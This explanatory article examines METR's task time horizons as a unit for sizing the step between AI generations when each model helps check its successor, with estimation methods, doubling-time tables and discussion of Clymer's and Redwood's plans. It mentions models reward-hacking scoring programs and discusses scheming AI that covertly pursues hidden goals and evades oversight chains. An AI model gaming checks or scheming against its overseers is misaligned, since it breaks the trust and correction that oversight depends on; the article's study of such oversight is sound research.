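# Task time horizons as a measure of how much oversight each new AI generation needs

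## Why task length is proposed as a unit for the step between AI generations

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in 2025 and has since published time horizons for successive models from several companies.

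Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its output is correct and whether it is doing what its developers intended. This gets harder as systems improve, but there is no agreed way to measure how much harder. One proposal is to use the task time horizon as the unit. If people check each new generation of AI with the help of the previous one, developers might be able to estimate how much more checking to expect from the number of times the horizon doubled between the two.

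### Systems that help to check their successors

The proposal rests on a bootstrapping argument about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers want. Common training methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, but OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In bootstrapping, people start by checking a system whose behaviour they can still judge. Once they trust it, it helps them check a somewhat more capable system, which then helps them check the next, and so on up to systems that no unaided person could judge.

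Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed an early version in the 2010s under the name iterated amplification. A person who hands parts of a question to several copies of an AI model can answer harder questions than they could alone. Developers train a new model to reproduce the team's answers, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat the process.

OpenAI adopted the general idea in July 2023, when it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, and gave it four years. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to align stronger systems iteratively. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP interview about the plan, describes the same order of work, in which the team would first build a trustworthy AI researcher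 and then solve the rest of the problem with its help. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but the plan remained popular. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, calls automating safety research "the main plan of many AI companies" in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how*.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) before attempting an aligned superintelligence. The term, which he takes from Leike, means AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could also build the MVP, and would then have a great deal of fast expert labour for the remaining work. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point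 at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Human reviewers could still be checking an alignment MVP, or even a much more capable system. Clymer goes further, and expects people to be obsolete as safety researchers long before the process ends.

How fast checking gets harder depends on who does it. If each generation doubles the length of task that AI can do, then after five generations an unaided human reviewer faces tasks 32 times as long as at the start, while a reviewing model from the fourth generation faces tasks only twice as long as those it can do itself.

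*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight. AI development is also speeding up. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes an 11-week METR review of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up came from its own AI helping with the research. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the published test scores that the figure is nearer 1.4. At either rate, developers have less time to verify each new model before it starts helping to build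 the next one.

### Why the steps have to be small

The chain of oversight works only if each checker can oversee the next system. Carlsmith gives an example of a gap that is probably too wide. He finds it hard to imagine average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, successfully evaluating new research in string theory, even with AI assistance.

Clymer quantified the step between AI generations in the discussion under his 2025 post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, had asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to report the good ones. Clymer answered with a deliberately concrete scheme that starts with an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. That AI creates a simulation of Yudkowsky working for six months, which creates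 one for twelve, and so on to many decades. At this rate, going from three months of work to about a thousand years takes twelve steps.

Clymer argued for small steps because they limit distribution shift, the difference between the situations in which developers test a system and those in which they use it. If the shift is slight, he argued, there is little reason for a system that behaved well on three-month tasks to behave very differently on six-month ones, unless it was faking good behaviour. The three-month systems would therefore have two jobs, to build a competent successor and to make sure that it is not faking. He was willing to bet that ten copies of a three-month system, working three months each, could verify that a six-month system was as competent as it should be, but he offered no experiment to support this.

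Replies criticised several parts of the scheme. Clymer thought a three-month system might produce six-month work by using many short-lived workers in place of one long-lived worker. One commenter denied that this substitution works, because some computations have to run in sequence and whatever one worker fails to write down is lost to the next. The commenter added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this years earlier, without success. If the commenter is right, a six-month task is more than two three-month tasks done in succession, and a checker cannot always divide long work into pieces short enough to judge. Clymer himself worried that small errors would compound along the chain. He hoped that a varied population of systems, each likely to fail in a different way, would detect and repair one another's errors, but said he did not know whether they could.

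Another reply compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer granted that control, in the sense of making a system unable to do harm, does not hold across such a chain, but he thinks trust does. Each system supervises its immediate successor on limited tasks and then trusts that successor to build the next one. Nobody at the bottom inspects the work at the top, and each check spans only a single doubling.

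Scheming is a harder objection because smaller steps don't address it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A commenter under Clymer's post expected the first three-month system to be scheming already, and thought that training against the signs of scheming would mostly make it better at scheming. Clymer agreed that preventing scheming in the early systems is most of the problem left to humans. He also called his doubling scheme "very suboptimal" and said he had chosen it as an illustration because it is easy to discuss. He expected developers to train stronger agents mainly on synthetic tasks whose answers can be scored against the truth instead.

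Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also favors modest steps, though without a ladder. It recommends handing safety work over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because less capable systems are less likely to scheme and partly because they are generally easier to oversee on a given task. It also defines a "deference-goodness tax", which comes close to measuring the effort each step requires. The tax is the effort spent on keeping AIs trustworthy and competent enough to be left in charge, as a share of the effort spent on reaching that level of capability. It could be negligible or ten times the capability effort. Redwood Research expresses it as a fraction of research effort or as months of lead time over rivals, and expects it to vary as capability grows. The tax does not provide a way to measure how far apart two systems are.

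### Task length as the unit

The obvious measures of the step between AI generations are poor. Version numbers are a marketing decision. The same number of months between releases represents twice as much progress if the pace has doubled. A typical benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, covers a narrow range of difficulty, so models soon go from failing nearly all of the questions to solving nearly all of them.

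METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed task length as a scale that covers a wide range of difficulty. METR timed people with the right expertise on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, and found that these times predicted whether a model would succeed. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. METR's explanation is that AI agents often have the skills for each action but fail to string many actions together. Earlier work with similar ideas includes a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", which also rates a system by the time a human expert would need for the task.

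A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour on bookkeeping would correctly complete about half of the jobs that take a trained bookkeeper an hour. It would nearly always succeed on two-minute jobs and seldom on jobs that take the bookkeeper a week. Horizons are measured in the bookkeeper's time, called the task's baseline time, although the system itself may need only a few minutes for any of these jobs. An employer who wants four jobs in five done correctly would look at the 80% horizon instead, which is much shorter.

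*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months.

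A generation is a model that succeeds an earlier one and that the earlier one could help to check or build. The step between two generations is the number of times the horizon doubles between them, or the base-2 logarithm of the new horizon divided by the old. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew by a factor of 4.5 from o1 to GPT-5, a step of a little over two doublings. The checker is the person or model that judges the work. Checking effort is the effort of judging one piece of work, and the oversight burden is the human and machine effort of judging, to a stated reliability, all the work that needs it.

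The oversight burden depends on how much a model produces as well as how long each task is. If a model writes a hundred reports a day and each takes half an hour to review, the burden is fifty hours a day. A successor can increase it by writing longer reports or more of them, but the time horizon bears only on length. Reviewers can also check work by means other than reading it. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it, for instance by studying how a model behaves on tasks where people can verify the answers and how well that behaviour carries over to tasks where they cannot. The effort needed to judge the process need not depend on the length of any particular task.

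Task length is attractive for oversight because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, the same unit as human checking. If a new model can do two-day tasks where the old one managed one-day tasks, a manager can at least ask how many reviewer hours a two-day task needs, a question that can't be asked about a benchmark score.

### The chain of four claims

The proposal in its full form is a reconstruction. Clymer supplies the picture of safe succession by doublings and METR supplies the measurement, and the two do not quite match. A faithful simulation of someone's three months of work has to be about as dependable as that person. A model with a 50% horizon of three months fails half of its three-month tasks. Neither source supplies the link from horizon to checking effort. Put together, the parts make a chain:

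1. Evaluators can measure time horizons well enough to compare one generation with the next.
2. A doubling is a step of constant size, so that going from one hour to two changes the checker's problem as much as going from one month to two.
3. Checking effort rises with task length in a known way, for human checkers and for weaker models.
4. The figure carries over from the tasks on which evaluators measure it to the work that matters for safety.

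With all four in place, a developer could plan ahead. A model two doublings beyond its predecessor could complete tasks four times as long. If reviewing effort grew in proportion to task length, each of the longest tasks would take four times as much effort to review. The developer could hire more reviewers, train the older model to do some of the reviewing, or choose a smaller step. Proportional growth is only an assumption, since people dispute whether checking work is easier than doing it.

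Measurement is the part that has received the most work, but METR's staff see problems even there. The full title of the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The last claim looks the most open to objection. METR's tasks, as Lee points out, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Safety research includes a good deal of this less defined work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it contains many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise, and that automating it could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent is scheming. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate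 it. They judge some work only by whether a number went up, and ordinary science by experiments and mathematics. For conceptual research they have little except thinking about it, and humanity has a weak record of reaching agreement that way. He expects much of alignment research to be ordinary science, and hopes that AI can do a great deal of that part first and use it to improve the checking of the rest. A horizon estimated on software tasks is most informative about work whose results people or programs can verify, but the bootstrapping plan also needs checkers for the conceptual work.

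## How a 50% time horizon is estimated

A 50% time horizon comes from a fitted curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the task's baseline time. The horizon is the baseline time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, though people often take them to mean how long the model can work on its own. According to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go, and they have less to look up. But a task that takes an engineer an hour counts as a one-hour task even if an agent works on it all night. So a reviewer can't infer from the horizon how long an agent will run or how long the record of its actions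 will be.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the procedure and the first suite of tasks, TH1 (Time Horizon 1), which METR released in March 2025. Its 170 tasks come from three collections. HCAST supplies 97 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven research engineering problems of eight hours each, such as making a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The other 66, called "software atomic actions", are single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. METR wrote them so that it could place models as weak as GPT-2 on the same scale.

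Between these extremes, one nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Clymer's doubling scheme relied on dividing work among many short-lived workers, but the long tasks in the suite are by design hard to divide this way.

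METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. For HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the models, with their screens recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The data for the suite come from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the baseline is two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that this average predicts model success better than the ordinary mean. They set the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, the time limit people had, and estimated the times of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

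The average excludes failed attempts. METR's pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to the next task, so many failures revealed little about how hard the task was. Excluding them probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa and colleagues also used the method they applied to models to compute a 50% horizon for the people themselves. It was about an hour and a half, even though people could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early, but it shows that an eight-hour horizon is not the same as what a person achieves in eight hours.

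### Running and scoring the models

A model needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model on the main suite with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, METR ran each task about eight times for the 2025 paper and now runs each one six times.

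The scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a passing threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Models sometimes get a program to pass work they have not done. METR searches for these reward hacks with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs alone should take about a day.

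### The later suites

TH1 soon became too easy for new models. For TH1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

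The new suite changed the estimated horizons of the same models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had also moved to new evaluation software, but running Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with both systems gave estimates of 289 and 270 minutes, a comparatively small difference. A horizon therefore depends on the suite as well as the model, so a developer comparing two generations should take both figures from the same suite.

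TH1.1 had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues introduced the next suite, TH2, in their November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program scored every task in TH1, so having researchers score results is a change that makes the measurement depend on human checking.

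### Fitting the curve

With a baseline time for every task and a set of passes and failures for the model, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of task length, the formula is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 H − log2 t)))

In this formula, t is a task's baseline time, p(t) is the predicted probability that the model completes a task of that length, and H is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals H, the difference between the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p(t) is one half. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's standard method fits H and b separately for each model, using the values that best match its recorded passes and failures.

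Models tend to pass or fail similar tasks together, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated ones. METR also adds regularization to the fit, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the regularization, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

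The slope is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write the curve so that the natural logarithm of the odds falls by b each time the task length doubles. Two horizons for the same model at different success rates are then enough to calculate b.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on TH1. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% the odds are even and the logarithm is 0, so the log-odds fall by 1.386 over log2(289/27) = 3.42 doublings of task length. The slope is therefore about 0.41 per doubling, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about two thirds. The odds are 2 to 3 at twice 289 minutes (a 40% chance)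 and 4 to 9 at four times that length (31%).

The same curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes. The odds at 95% are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944. Dividing that by 0.41 gives a little over seven doublings, so 289 minutes is halved that many times.

### Why the two-minute figure is weak

The 95% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape, and there are signs that it does not. Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the atomic actions, which take less than a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take longer. Two minutes is close to that jump. They also watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so baseline times for short tasks partly measure this overhead.

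METR assumes that task difficulty rises linearly with the log of task length. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the TH1.1 data with a flexible curve instead and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds for Claude Opus 4.5, shortening a task from 27 minutes to 2 would raise the model's chance of success by much less than the 15 percentage points that the logistic curve predicts.

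Scoring errors also matter more at high success rates. If the scoring programs wrongly reject one correct result in twenty, even a perfect model scores only 95%. Kwa and colleagues concluded that their data could not support a confident estimate of the 95% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

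Comparison with a second model shows how unstable the tail of the curve is. tdo (2025), in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore had about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon but almost the same 80% horizon. If both curves are extended to shorter tasks, they cross at about 20 minutes, and GPT-5 has the longer 95% horizon, at nearly four minutes compared with two.

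The more likely explanation is that the slopes are noisy, though the newer model may have improved on long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones. Nguyen and Fithian tested a variant, first tried in work for METR, in which all models share one slope. They fitted it on part of the data and used it to predict the rest, and it beat METR's separate slopes on eleven of twelve accuracy measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a ratio of about five is probably a better planning figure than Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of eleven.

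### What a 50% success rate means for a checker

At the 50% horizon, half of the results are wrong, and a reviewer has to find out which. Suppose the reviewer catches nine out of ten faulty results and never rejects a good one. Out of 100 results at the 50% horizon, the reviewer accepts 50 good ones and 5 faulty ones, so about 9% of the accepted work is wrong. Out of 100 results at the 80% horizon, the same reviewer accepts 80 good ones and 2 faulty ones, so only 2.4% is wrong. To reach 2.4% at the 50% horizon, the reviewer could miss only one faulty result in forty instead of one in ten. The longer tasks therefore require a more accurate reviewer to reach the same error rate, whether or not they also take longer to review.

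Running a model again and comparing its answers can expose only some of its mistakes. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range around its 50% horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs can expose an unreliable answer in the mixed group. But where the model always fails, a checker who trusts agreement between runs could accept a mistake that the model repeats in every run.

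### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord proposed a simpler relation between task length and success in 2025. He treated an agent's work as survival analysis treats the life of a patient or a machine part, with some chance of a fatal event in each unit of time. If a long task is a chain of smaller steps, all of which have to go right, and the chance of a fatal mistake is the same for every minute of human working time, then success decays like a radioactive substance. The 50% horizon H is the half-life:

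p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. There is no separate slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. If the 50% horizon is H, the 80% horizon is H × log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32 H.

The published horizons don't fit the half-life model well. From Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. For GPT-5, it predicts 44 minutes, and the published figure was 25. For OpenAI's o3, tdo quotes a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20, while the model predicts 30. The predictions are too high in all three cases. Kwa and colleagues also report 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, whereas Ord's ratio is about three.

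The table compares the two curves for Claude Opus 4.5, calculated from the TH1 horizons.

| Task length | Success on the logistic curve | Success on the half-life model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Little of the gap comes from METR reading its 80% horizons off a logistic curve, which has a different shape from Ord's. A logistic curve as steep at its midpoint as Ord's would have a slope of about 0.96, but the slopes for these three models are between 0.41 and 0.63. Measured success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies.

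A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64, but METR saw consistent success on around a third. Ord's assumption could still hold within each task if each had its own half-life. Averaged over the suite, the hard tasks would lower the success rate at short lengths and the easy ones would raise it at long lengths, as in the table. But then a checker could infer little about a particular task from the half-life of the whole suite.

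Agents also fix some of their mistakes, so the hazard has to count only the errors they fail to fix. That rate has probably changed between generations. Kwa and colleagues found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 of the 31 failed runs they examined, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

The two curves differ most in relative terms at the high success rates where a developer might consider leaving work unchecked. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% horizon is 21 minutes under the half-life model and two minutes under the logistic curve. The 99% horizon is four minutes under the half-life model and about seven seconds under the logistic curve. METR's suites can't show which curve is more accurate, so a developer who wanted to exempt short tasks from review would have to measure the error rate on those tasks directly.

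## Counting the step between generations in doublings

As a formula, the step s between two generations is:

s = log2(H_new / H_old)

The step is 1 if the horizon doubled, 2 if it quadrupled, and one half if it grew by about 40%. Steps add, so if a model is one doubling ahead of its predecessor, and the predecessor was two doublings ahead of the model before it, the newest horizon is three doublings ahead of the oldest, or eight times as long.

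One doubling of the time horizon improves a model's performance only modestly. If the old and new models both have a 50% horizon five times as long as their 80% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found, a doubling multiplies the odds of success on any task by about 1.8. This raises a 50% success rate to about 65%, and a 20% success rate to about 31%. The older model can therefore still do many of the tasks it would have to check.

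### Steps in METR's January 2026 table

In METR's January 2026 table for the TH1.1 suite, four models in turn had the longest time horizon during 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), o3 (121 minutes), GPT-5 (214 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). The steps between them were log2(121/60) = 1.0, log2(214/121) = 0.8 and log2(320/214) = 0.6 doublings, a total of 2.4 doublings in nine months.

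The steps seem to be shrinking, but the horizons of the same models on the older TH1 suite give the opposite impression.

| Step | TH1 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Whole series | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Most of the disagreement comes from GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55% between the suites. GPT-5 is the end of one step and the start of the next, so raising its horizon lengthens the first step and shortens the second by the same amount. These changes cancel over the whole series, so the total depends only on the estimates for the first and last models. A developer can therefore be more confident about the distance covered in three generations than about any single step, but a plan in which each generation checks the next depends on the single steps.

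METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the second column is not simply a corrected version of the first. Mixing the columns is worse than using either one alone. Comparing GPT-5's 138 minutes on TH1 with Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on TH1.1 would give a step of 1.2 doublings, which is larger than the step on either suite.

### Steps along the frontier and within one company

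The four models in the table come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they trace the frontier, the series of models from any company that held the record when they came out. Steps along the frontier show how fast the best available AI is improving, but a company would more naturally check a new model with its own previous one, whose training it knows. If it used a rival's model, it might have to show the rival the work of an unreleased system.

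The TH1.1 table lists three Anthropic models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 60 minutes, Claude Opus 4, with 101 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4 was 0.75 doublings ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.66 doublings ahead of Claude Opus 4, but only 0.6 doublings ahead of the previous record holder.

Gaps in the data explain part of the larger figure. METR measures public frontier models and sometimes skips releases, and it re-estimated only some of its older results for TH1.1. The TH1 table includes two more Anthropic models between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which divide the step into 0.4 doublings to Claude Opus 4.1, 0.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 to Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check Claude Opus 4.5, the step would have been 1.2 doublings; with Claude Opus 4 as the checker, it would have been 1.7.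 Because the step depends on both models, a developer has to say which model is doing the checking before anyone can calculate it.

The next record shows the same difference. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee notes that this was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier, so the frontier step was one doubling. Among Anthropic's own models, the step was about 1.2 doublings, and it took two and a half months, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both step sizes are rough, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

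### How the doubling time sets the step

If the horizon doubles every D months and a developer finishes a new generation every Δ months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(Δ/D) between generations. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives:

s = Δ / D

The expected step is the interval between generations divided by the doubling time. A developer can choose the interval but has to estimate the doubling time from past models. That estimate depends heavily on which years it covers.

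METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models from 2019 to 2025. It got the same result, 196 days, when it combined the TH1.1 horizons with older estimates for the models before 2023. For models since 2023 alone, the doubling time is 131 days on TH1.1 and 165 on TH1. For models since 2024 alone, it is 89 days on TH1.1 and 109 on TH1. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

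| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Step if a new generation comes every four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.6 |
| Models since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 7 times | 0.9 |
| Models since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.1 |

When time horizons double every seven months, releasing a new generation every four months makes each step 4/7 of a doubling, or about 0.57, and tasks get about one and a half times as long. The same schedule gives a step of 1.1 doublings if horizons double every 3.6 months, and tasks more than double in length. A company that kept this schedule as the doubling time shortened would therefore nearly double its step without choosing to.

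The 3.6-month figure is longer than the 89-day one, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. METR calculated the 89-day figure before the regularization fix that lowered the horizons of recent models. Estimates over short windows also depend heavily on individual models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Five months later, with Claude Opus 4.5 in the data, METR's figure for all models since 2024 was 109 days on the same suite.

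Even a good estimate of the doubling time gives only an average step. When the Effective Altruism Forum post made its forecast for 2026, the best horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, or nearly two doublings. The post's guess was 24 hours, to allow for faster progress. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 alone covered more than half of the doublings needed to reach 24 hours. A developer who had planned a year's checking around the trend would have needed much of it in the first two months.

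To limit every step to one doubling, a developer has to produce and check a new generation at least once per doubling time, which is every seven months at the old rate and every 3.6 months at the recent one. The limit doesn't slow progress, since a developer can meet it by checking more intermediate models. But if progress speeds up, keeping to the limit leaves the people and models doing the checking less time for each generation.

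### Models that the public never sees

Public release dates don't reliably show the interval between generations, because companies release some models long after training them and never release others. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week review that found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment covers three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

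These models are one to two months apart, or at most about three. If their horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of one to two months would be 0.3 to 0.6 doublings. An outsider who saw a public release every four months would calculate a step of 1.1 doublings. So if Anthropic checks each internal model with the one before it, public releases make the step look larger than it is.

The step can also be larger than it looks. A cautious company might not trust a newly trained model to check others, and might use only an older, well-tested one. Suppose its trusted model dates from April and it wants to check a model finished in October. At the 3.6-month doubling rate, that six-month gap is a step of 1.7 doublings. If the company also tests and approves new models in July and September, the largest step is three months, or 0.8 doublings. The training dates are the same in both cases, so the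 difference depends on how many of the intermediate models the company checks well enough to rely on.

Anthropic could calculate these steps if it measured the horizons of its internal models, but the evidence for its speed-up comes mainly from a different measure. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic maintains its own version, called AECI. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

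Dividing the horizon doubling time by 1.9 on that basis would be wrong. AECI is measured in points, and its growth rate would carry over to horizons only if a point equalled the same number of doublings at every level of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists two limits of the index that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

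AECI shows how leaving out internal models can distort a trend. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but that this reading no longer holds once the internal models are added. The difference affects plans for oversight, because a lasting speed-up calls for more checks every year rather than the one unusually thorough check that a single jump would need.

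Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), confirmed that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

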